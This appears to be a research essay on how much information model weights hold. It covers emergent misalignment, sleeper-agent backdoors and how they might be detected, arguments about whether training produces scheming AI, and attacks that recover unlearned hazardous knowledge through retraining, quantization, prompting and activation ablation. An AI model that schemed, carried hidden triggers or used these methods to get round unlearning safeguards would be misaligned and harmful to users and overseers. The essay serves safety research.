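A small update can be enough to change a model's behaviour very generally. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. In 2025 Turner and colleagues showed that a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest kind, can cause this. For a 5,000 by 14,000 weight matrix, the adapter consists of one column and one row, so training adjusts 19,000 numbers instead of 70 million.

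At 16 bits each, 19,000 numbers hold at most 304,000 bits, about as much as two thirds of a novel. They can't contain a separate instruction for every situation in which the model misbehaves, so most of what the misbehaviour requires must already be in the frozen weights.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) supports this explanation. Adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity was enough to cause broad misbehaviour, and most of the harmful effect came from a few directions. The same pattern had almost no effect in some later layers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is and compares a single rank-1 adapter with a larger rank-32 set in a 14-billion-parameter model.

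Emergent misalignment is evidence about how much capacity a sleeper behaviour's switch needs, although it has no trigger and so is not itself a sleeper behaviour. If one direction can turn on broad misbehaviour, a sleeper behaviour only has to connect its test for the trigger to that direction.

### When a defender can recognize the trigger

A model's capacity also affects whether anyone can defend against a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about models that answer yes or no:

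1. The attacker chooses an original model f from some class of models, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second model from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and must tell which.

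The relevant measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible labeling. For a linear unit with two weights, it is 2. If d is the VC dimension, a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. As d grows, this probability approaches 1 if and only if ε shrinks faster than 1/d. A defence is therefore possible when the backdoor is rare compared with the capacity of the class.

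In the proof, the defender collects the suspicious model's answers to a random sample of inputs, uses them to predict its answer to the input in question, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. The defender repeats this several times with new samples and takes a majority vote. Each sample must be much larger than d to predict well, but smaller than about 1/ε so that it probably misses the inputs the attacker changed. Both are possible only if d is far below 1/ε. If the class is rich enough to fit any labeling of the possible inputs, the attacker can change the answer to a single input, and the altered model looks as normal as the original.

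An upper limit on bits helps the defender here. A class with VC dimension d contains at least 2^d different models, and N parameters of b bits each allow at most 2^(bN) models, so d is at most bN. That is 128 billion for yes-or-no models with 8 billion 16-bit parameters. If all five-token sequences are equally likely, a random five-token trigger occurs about once in 3 × 10^23 inputs. This is far rarer than one in 128 billion, so in principle the defender almost always wins.

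The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. Efficient defences exist for some simpler classes of functions, including any that a computer can learn efficiently. But cryptographic results show that no feasible method can detect certain backdoors, even with full access to the weights.

The guarantee also requires the trigger to be chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for an AI that cooperates only while it detects signs of training. That trigger results from the training data and the model's design, not from a random choice. A developer does have one advantage over the defender in the game, which is access to the whole training process.

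### Are small models easy to check?

Christiano and colleagues found a defence for decision trees that uses the model's structure instead of sampling its answers. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series of questions to single them out, so the defender can flag any input whose answer lies unusually deep in the tree. This takes no longer than running the tree once, though the proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

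Neural networks have no such obvious sign, even when they are tiny. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did this work, has released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as hard tests for anyone trying to understand a model completely (Alignment Research Center, *AlgZoo*). One task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Hilton (2026) writes in *Miniature mathematical mysteries* that networks with only dozens to hundreds of parameters can be "remarkably challenging to fully interpret". The largest network the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, according to 4o4-ai's summary of the release, also titled *AlgZoo*.

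Thirty-two parameters of 32 bits each hold at most 1,024 bits, which is enough for 13 five-token triggers. A network that people can't yet fully explain may therefore be large enough to store several. Whether testing can replace an explanation depends on the number of possible inputs. A model with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 input combinations, so people can test them all, however many parameters it has. Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impossible as input sequences get longer, even for a tiny model.

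Human understanding may not be necessary, either. The Alignment Research Center wants algorithms that estimate a model's behaviour from its structure. According to *Competing with sampling*, the explanation such an algorithm uses could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The motivating example in *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton's team tested ways of estimating such small probabilities on transformers with one to four layers. More recently, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported much better estimates than random sampling gives for wide networks with random weights. The next step is trained networks, where a sleeper behaviour would be.

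### Would training choose a hidden goal?

Researchers planted the sleeper behaviours in these experiments, but ordinary training might also produce a model that behaves well only to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023) calls this scheming in *Scheming AIs* and gives it a probability of about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its situation and has had standard training.

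Some people expect scheming because a schemer's goal could be simpler than the more specific goal a well-behaved model needs, such as being honest and helpful. Nearly any long-term goal could give a model a reason to behave well for now, so training could settle on whichever one takes the least space.

Carlsmith estimates how much space a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters. A schemer can't save those, because it has to understand honesty to pass for an honest model. The two models differ only in which concept serves as the goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, an efficient code can specify any one of them with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth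 of the model.

The same calculation rebuts the claim that a model is too small to have a hidden goal. Once a model has the relevant concept, pointing to it as the goal takes fewer bits than specifying a five-token trigger. A schemer also has to work out when to behave well and when to stop, which takes computation and perhaps more parameters. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

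Whether 50 bits matter depends on how training selects a model. If simpler goals are useful only because they free parameters for other uses, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion hardly matters. But suppose training in effect picks at random among all settings of the weights that perform well. If the weights have B bits and a goal fixes k of them, the other B − k are free, so 2^(B−k) settings have that goal. Each bit saved then doubles a goal's chances, and saving 50 bits multiplies them by about 10^15. Any extra bits that scheming requires reduce its chances at the same rate.

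Another argument is that training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. Carlsmith doubts this strict version, because training does not select goals at random. Even if there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, 100 training steps that each halved the possibilities would overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take it seriously unless something specific makes it unlikely.

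Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions because the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly every function that gets those 992 right is wrong on almost all the others, so by counting functions we would wrongly expect the network to fail on them too.

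Limited space explains only part of this. Specifying an arbitrary answer to each of the 100 million problems takes about 179 megabytes, so a network with fewer than 89 million 16-bit parameters could not represent most of these functions. But Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data. Real networks therefore have room for bad solutions, but ordinary training rarely finds them. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

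Critics replied in the comments that one should count settings of the weights rather than functions. A simple rule leaves more bits free than a long list of exceptions, so more settings implement it, and the count correctly predicts that networks generalize. This answers the addition example well, but it means that the number of possible goals is not enough, because one also has to know how many bits each goal takes in a real network. Belrose and Pope think that the known tendencies of training are evidence against scheming. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour completely in response to subtle cues.

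One commenter defended their view with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. An agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in just a few per cent of the training levels fixed this, although countless other wrong rules would also have fitted the new levels. Another commenter objected that a schemer would pass any such test, since behaving well in training serves whatever goal it has. The agent was far too simple to scheme, so its quick correction is little evidence about a model that could.

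The dispute was still going in May 2026, when *Counting arguments in AI safety* compared it to a paradox about circles. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line is drawn across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if its two endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if its midpoint is a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point anywhere in the circle. A "random" line is undefined until someone specifies how to choose it, and the same is true of a random goal.

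One reply was that a computer can hold only finitely many settings of the weights, and that friendly goals would be extremely rare under almost any distribution over those settings that isn't designed to favour such goals. The post's author answered that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence about AI goals, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how developers train models.

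## Can counting show that knowledge has been removed?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen knowledge, such as one person's data, a copyrighted book or facts that could help someone build a weapon. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that some unlearning methods accidentally train a model to treat words from the unwanted material as triggers, so its answers get worse whenever those words appear, even in harmless questions. This is close to planting a sleeper behaviour. The triggered response takes few bits to store, and the unwanted knowledge can remain in the model.

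### Removing and blocking

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of information. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights would look no different had the true answer been 1949 instead of 1948, apart from the random variation between training runs. In symbols,

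I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. A model that has only learned to refuse the question, or to answer it at random, can fail this condition badly.

Most methods use a forget set, which contains the unwanted material, and a retain set, which stands for everything the model should still know.

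- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, so that each step makes the unwanted texts less probable. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the unwanted texts as examples of bad answers and makes them less probable than they were in the original model.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted topics towards a random pattern, while keeping it the same on other topics.
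- Pruning deletes the neurons that matter most for the unwanted material.
- Distillation trains a second model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the first.

The facts that people want to remove from a model take up very little room, so the model can still have room for them after pruning or after distillation into a smaller student. Deeb and Roger's test sets have 785 facts each. At a generous 50 bits per fact, that is about 39,000 bits, which 20,000 parameters could hold at 2 bits each. A model that started with 8 billion parameters and lost half of them would still have 4 billion.

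Pruning can delete the particular neurons a model relies on. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) removed 2% of the neurons in the feed-forward (MLP) layers at a time and found that accuracy fell more on the unwanted task than on the retained one. This finding concerns which neurons the model was using, and it must be judged by tests of the model's behaviour. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) adds that nobody knows how much such pruning damages a model's other abilities.

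### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If a model answers the unwanted questions again after some retraining, the retraining may simply have taught it the answers. Deeb and Roger designed their test to exclude this:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into a set T of 628 facts and a set V of 157.
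4. Retrain the model on T only, and test it on V.

They used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. The facts came from twentieth-century events, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and WMDP, a set of questions used as a harmless proxy for knowledge about weapons. The researchers used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%.

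RMU and gradient difference clearly reduced accuracy on the unlearned facts, and the wrong-answer method reduced it less. For every method and all three sources, retraining on T brought accuracy on V back to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. Even when much stronger unlearning with RMU cut accuracy on retained knowledge to 25% in one series of runs, retraining recovered most of the unlearned facts.

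The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 65%, then 88% of that is 57%, so the model has regained about 80% of its original margin over guessing.

### What the retraining could not have supplied

The inference from this test is a sound use of counting. T contains no information about the answers to V, so they must have come from the weights.

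One of Deeb and Roger's further experiments shows how many bits this involves. They trained a model on randomly generated birth years, adjusting only the first half of its layers, and then unlearned some of these birth years by adjusting only the second half. The facts therefore had to be in the first half still. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the chosen people to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. To answer a share a of four-option questions correctly when all options are equally likely, a model needs at least

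2 − h(a) − (1 − a) × log₂ 3

bits per question, where h is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. For guessing (a = 25%) this is zero. For 83% it is 1.07 bits, or about 168 bits for 157 questions. The birth years in T are random and supply none of them. Picking the best of six learning rates with six stopping points each, as Deeb and Roger did in their main experiments, adds at most 5.2 bits.

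They also retrained a model that had never seen the birth years, and it reached at most 31.2% on V. Picking the best of many noisy scores could explain the few points above 25%.

The inference is a little weaker with real facts, since retraining might teach a model how to do well on a particular kind of test. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. Deeb and Roger reduce this problem by removing related questions and by comparing with the original model after the same retraining, since it would have learned the same tricks.

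Some attacks need no facts from the forget set. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) restored nearly all of the original performance by training on unrelated data. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, or rewording the question, sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes an attack by Łucki and colleagues that changes no weights. It blocks certain directions in the model's internal activity, which brought accuracy on WMDP's biology questions back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

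### Facts added by fine-tuning

Many tests of unlearning fine-tune a model on invented facts and then try to remove them. This makes it easy to know exactly what the model learned, but it can make unlearning look more effective than it is. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birth years in the usual way and then tried to remove them. Retraining after gradient difference or the wrong-answer method recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, about what a model that had never seen the birth years achieved. Only RMU left the facts easy to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse, while pretraining embeds facts more deeply.

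*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* repeated this test and got a less favourable result. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the birth years from 99.3% to 23.5%, but retraining brought it back to 87.2%. Retraining after gradient difference brought accuracy back to 80.2%, although the unlearning had been weak. Facts from fine-tuning are therefore not always easy to erase. Even when a method removes them, that doesn't show it can remove facts from pretraining, which are the ones people usually want to remove.

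### Newer methods on the same test

Several recent methods do much better. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* argues that older methods change a few "cover layers", which filter out the unwanted knowledge while other layers keep it. Its method inserts blocks of layers from the unlearned model into the original model, freezes the rest and unlearns again, so that the frozen layers can't be changed to hide the knowledge. Retraining then raised accuracy on WMDP only from 29.2% to 38.8%, whereas it fully restored the original accuracy after gradient ascent.

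*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing unlearning methods mainly change a model's internal activity along a few directions, which are shared by many texts and account for most of the variation in that activity. Retraining quickly reverses these changes. Xiao and colleagues subtract the shared directions before calculating what to unlearn, which shifts the changes to the many weaker directions. Their best results combine this with two other techniques. One makes the outputs of the MLP layers as unlike the original outputs as possible, and the other, from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), removes shared directions from each update.

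The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing gives about 25.

| Facts | Original model | RMU, before and after retraining | Best new combination, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, cyber attacks | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| Years of events | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The new combination also did little damage, keeping accuracy on MMLU within about one percentage point of the original 65.1%, while RMU lowered it to between 45% and 57%.

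These results leave two explanations open. The knowledge may be gone, or it may be somewhere this kind of retraining cannot easily reach. The theory that Xiao and colleagues offer for their success is compatible with the second. They estimate that after t steps of retraining, the share of the change that has been undone along a given direction is

1 − exp(−c × σ² × t),

where σ² is how much the activity varies along that direction and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. They also argue that along the weak directions the updates from different examples cancel out, so that even unlimited retraining might not restore them. In both cases the formula describes how hard a change is to undo, which is a different quantity from the number of bits the weights still hold about the answers. Xiao and colleagues themselves warn against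 treating unlearning as a complete guarantee, since they did not test every way of recovering knowledge.

### Lower precision can bring knowledge back

Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits, which is called quantization, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding leaves less room for information, yet it can bring back knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to protect the model's other abilities. The unlearned models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

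In one experiment, the forget set was the *Harry Potter* novels. The original model scored 99.8 out of 100 for how closely its continuations matched the real text. A version of gradient ascent reduced the score to 13.0, and rounding to 4 bits then raised it to 75.6. A model trained without the novels scored 14.3 before rounding and 13.6 after it, so rounding alone does not produce matching text.

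Unlearning typically changes each weight very little, because larger changes would damage the model's other knowledge. Zhang and colleagues report that unlearning often uses learning rates of 0.00001 or less, whereas Llama 3 8B was trained at up to 0.0003. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. Rounding to 4 bits then moves every weight to the nearest multiple of 25, and rounding to 8 bits to the nearest multiple of about 1.56. If unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33, rounding to 4 bits erases the change because both values become 25, but at 8 bits they become 29.7 and 32.8. This fits the experiments, in which rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

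*QUAIL* (2026) formally states that rounding cancels unlearning if most weights change by less than half a rounding step. This does not hold as a general rule, because a weight near a rounding boundary can cross it with a much smaller change. If weights are spread evenly, changing each by a tenth of a step moves about one in ten to a new rounded value. The smaller the changes, the closer the rounded model is to a rounded copy of the original.

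The experiment is even stronger evidence than retraining that the knowledge was never removed. Simple rounding uses no data beyond the weights, and a fixed calculation on the weights cannot add information about a novel, so any information about *Harry Potter* in the rounded model was already in the unlearned model. The case also shows that file size can mislead, since the rounded model has a smaller file but reproduced far more of the text.

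Zhang and colleagues tried larger learning rates, restricted to the parts of the model most involved with the unwanted texts. In the *Harry Potter* experiment, this kept the score at about 16 even after rounding. But the results depended heavily on the settings, and with one method the model's score on factual questions fell to zero. *KUDA* (2026), a newer method, largely keeps its effect at both 8 and 4 bits. This shows that its changes are too large for rounding to cancel, but not that they erased anything.

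### Never learning the material

The surest way to keep a fact out of the weights is to keep it out of the training data. If the data would have been the same whichever way the fact had turned out, the trained weights cannot contain information about it, and Deeb and Roger's condition holds automatically. But the guarantee holds only if the filter is perfect, and it does not cover facts the model can infer from the remaining data.

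O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter searched for terms that another language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. The stricter version discarded every document with at least two such terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the documents flagged in the final stage, kept those classified as harmless, and discarded only 5.0% of that stage's documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

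The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and much worse on WMDP's biology questions. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the papers the filter was built to exclude. The protection held for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics.

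All these models have the same number of parameters, so the filtered ones had just as much room for the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, even found that filtering works better on larger models. They removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, and their largest models then needed 7,000 times as much compute to learn the same amount of medicine.

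Filtering controls what the weights contain, but a model can also use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning together with a summary in the prompt. An agent with a search tool could find such a summary itself.

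Retraining without the unwanted texts gives the cleanest result, so it can also serve as a standard for other methods. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) required a model to pass several tests at once, including membership inference, a change in behaviour on the deleted texts, and preserved general ability. Where all the tests were valid, models retrained from scratch passed in all three runs, and none of the unlearning methods that needed less compute did. Those methods changed too little when applied weakly and damaged the model when applied strongly. An ordinary update that deleted nothing also shifted the measure of behaviour, so a shift alone is poor evidence of deletion.

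Developers can also try to confine unwanted knowledge while the model is learning it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method in which texts labelled as unwanted change only designated parameters, which the developer later removes. Unlike ordinary pruning, this gives a reason to expect the knowledge to be in the removed parameters. When the filter mislabels some texts, the method can work better than discarding the labelled ones, because unlabelled texts on the same topic also tend to change mainly the designated parameters. Any changes those texts make to other parameters remain after the removal.

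### Distilling after unlearning

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive and requires labeling all its training data first. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper alternative. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone. Then they trained two student models to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the oracle.

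The two students differed as soon as the researchers trained them on Korean. The one that started from the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights took about as long as the oracle. The same happened with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

The two students had the same size and nearly the same outputs, so neither capacity nor visible behaviour can explain the difference between them. It must come from what was left in the first student's weights. This shows that a model can appear to have lost knowledge that it still has. Distillation helps because the student starts with fresh weights and learns only from outputs in which the unwanted ability no longer shows.

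In practice there is no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues unlearned the bilingual model by ordinary methods and distilled the result into random weights. The students learned Korean much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. To save effort, the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting afresh:

θ_new = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N,

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α determines how much of the old weights to give up. They then repaired the damaged model by distillation. Higher values of α made it slower to relearn and more expensive to repair. At the strongest setting it was as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing effort, and only 0.01% of the training data needed labels.

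The results were weaker on a more realistic task. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter model, relearning again became slower, but MMLU accuracy fell by almost 5 points. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original training.

Distillation does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone either. For every token, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which can carry far more bits than a few hidden facts require. If the teacher's outputs still reveal something after unlearning, the student can learn it. In the arithmetic experiment, the unlearning method that left the most multiplication and division in the teacher's answers also gave the least protection after distillation.

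### When nothing comes back

Neither fast nor slow relearning reliably shows whether knowledge was removed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical documents, 20% of the total, from a training set and trained a model with about a billion parameters on the rest. The model then needed only 100,000 tokens (about the length of a novel) from PubMed, a collection of medical papers, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. It relearned this quickly even though it had never seen the discarded documents, presumably because predicting a medical paper depends partly on knowing its style and vocabulary, which the model can learn from the retraining data. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing facts that the retraining data do not contain.

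Slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. Glarou and Jaggi trained another model on the same filtered data, but also ran a gradient ascent step on some of the discarded medical documents at regular intervals. This model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as the model trained only on the filtered data. But of the two, only this model had weights influenced by the medical documents, so under the information-based definition it may hold more about them than the model that relearned quickly.

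Deeb and Roger say that their test cannot certify removal. Retraining on T works because unlearning tends to hide all the facts in the same way, so uncovering some uncovers the rest. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, the test might not detect any of them.

Encryption gives an extreme example. Suppose someone encrypts 157 random four-option answers (314 bits), stores only the encrypted version in the weights, and keeps the 128-bit key elsewhere. Retraining on other facts would not recover any of the answers. But anyone who has the weights needs at most 128 more bits to know all 314, so the weights must still hold at least 186 bits about the answers. Ordinary unlearning is unlikely to produce anything like this, so if many different attacks fail to recover the knowledge, that is good evidence that it is gone.

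## When does counting bits prove something?

The encrypted answers were random, so no code could shorten them, and counting bits could prove how much the weights still held. Random data is also the clearest case where the parameter-count argument is valid.

### Random secrets

Suppose a developer creates K secrets of s bits each by tossing coins and trains a model on them. Someone else gets the finished weights, which take up B bits, and runs a fixed program that reads the secrets out. For each setting of the weights, the program outputs one list of K secrets, so it can output at most 2^B different lists. The coin tosses could have produced 2^(Ks) lists, all equally likely. The chance that the program can output the right one is therefore at most

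2^B / 2^(Ks) = 2^(B − Ks).

A program with 6 bits of weights, for instance, can output at most 64 of the 256 possible lists of two 4-bit secrets, so if the secrets are random, it gets both right at most a quarter of the time. This limit holds for any training method and any amount of computing power. Morin, Mulzer and Reddad (2016), in *Encoding Arguments*, call the general result the Uniform Encoding Lemma. It is also why almost no random string can be shortened by much.

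A model with one billion parameters at 16 bits each has 16 billion bits, which is room for 125 million 128-bit encryption keys. If it has to store one more key, the chance of recovering all of them is at most 2^(−128), or about 3 in 10^39.

For a single key, the formula gives 2 to the power of almost 16 billion. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so this rules out nothing. If the training data contains a billion keys, the model must fail to return about 870 million of them, but any particular key can be among the ones it does return. (The limit here is about 129 million keys instead of 125 million, to allow for settings of the weights that also get some keys right by luck.)

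The proof has three conditions:

- The secrets are random and independent of each other. Passwords that people choose don't qualify. If one person in a hundred picks the same password, this proof can count only 6.6 bits per password, however long the passwords are.
- Nothing outside the weights depends on the secrets. Every bit of a hint in the prompt, the program or a search tool adds 1 to the exponent, and so does every bit gained by keeping the best of many attempts.
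- B includes every bit of the weights, not just a measured capacity such as 3.6 bits per parameter.

### Imperfect recall

The formula covers a program that must get everything right, but models often recall things only some of the time. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, prove a bound for this case, for ordinary bits as a first step towards their results on quantum ones. If a program can look up any one of m random bits and get it right with probability p, the storage must be at least

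(1 − H(p)) × m bits,

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The proof is short. Before anyone reads the weights, there are m bits of uncertainty. A prediction that is right with probability p leaves at most H(p) bits of uncertainty about each of them. The weights must have supplied the difference, and they can't supply more bits than they have. Ambainis and colleagues also construct codes that come very close to this minimum.

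Storing a random yes-or-no fact at 90% accuracy takes at least 0.53 bits, so 16 billion bits of weights can hold at most about 30 billion such facts. At 60% accuracy, the minimum falls to 0.03 bits per fact and the limit rises to about 550 billion facts. So a claim that a set of facts doesn't fit is incomplete unless it states the accuracy assumed.

The accuracy may also differ from fact to fact, in which case the storage must be at least the sum of 1 − H(p) over all the facts, as *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (2009) notes. Suppose the weights hold 100 bits about 1,000 random yes-or-no facts. Those bits could allow either 68% accuracy on every fact, or perfect accuracy on 100 facts and guesses on the other 900. Only the second option lets anyone learn a particular fact for certain.

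### From knowledge to size

The bound also gives a minimum size for a model based on what it can reproduce, even if its developer keeps the size secret. A model that returns a million random 128-bit keys without outside help must have at least about 128 million bits of weights, or 8 million 16-bit parameters.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI, tries to estimate the size of commercial models in a similar way, using real facts. Li collected 1,400 questions and used six models of increasing size to sort them into seven tiers of obscurity. A question belongs in tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that all six got wrong. Many of the hard questions ask when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li later removed 89 questions, mostly because of ambiguous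 names, which left 1,311.

To calibrate the test, Li gave it to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line to their scores. On that line, each tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 percentage points. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). A closed model's estimated size is the parameter count at which the line matches its score, with a 90% interval from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the estimate was within a factor of two of the actual size for 72% of the models.

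These estimates are not proofs. At 9 bits each, the 1,311 answers total fewer than 12,000 bits, which about 740 parameters could hold. The questions cover only a sample of what a model knows, and extrapolating from a score on them to trillions of parameters depends entirely on the fitted line.

A model can score low for reasons other than its size. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, whereas the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. In tier 5, the newer model refused to answer 85% of the questions and the older one only 15%. Based on the fitted line, their scores would imply that the newer model is less than one-twentieth the size of the older one. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

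Recall also depends on training data, so although high recall can show that a model is large, low recall can't show that it is small. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on ordinary text with models of the same size trained on anonymized text. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 40.3% after ordinary training and 3.8% after training on the anonymized text.

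The choice of questions also affects the result, because models know facts that many web pages mention. Li found that models recognized computer scientists with distinctive names about twice as often as those with common East Asian names and similar citation counts. For questions about institutions and places, the number of visits to the English Wikipedia article predicted well how many models knew the answer.

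The greatest problem is how much the estimates depend on the scoring rule. The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two errors. The first version subtracted points for wrong answers, but its code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This favoured small models, which guess more. Also, 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both errors reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion.

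Li accepted the criticism and listed the results of other reasonable choices, which put GPT-5.5 between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion parameters. The revised paper no longer subtracts points for wrong answers and gives 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. A good fit to the open models doesn't show which scoring rule is best. Sturb and LawrenceC tried a smaller penalty that fitted them better, with an R² of 0.925, but its estimates for the closed models seemed too low to them. Only two of the calibration points are at a trillion parameters or more, so the largest closed models lie beyond most of the data.

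Li's finding that models of a given size have hardly improved at recalling obscure facts is more reliable, because it compares models of known size and doesn't require extending the line to larger ones. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis with adjustments for developer and model family, without the open models that define the tiers, and with and without the scoring error. The trend stayed close to zero every time. By contrast, open models of a given size have improved by about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

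### What a shared adapter can leak

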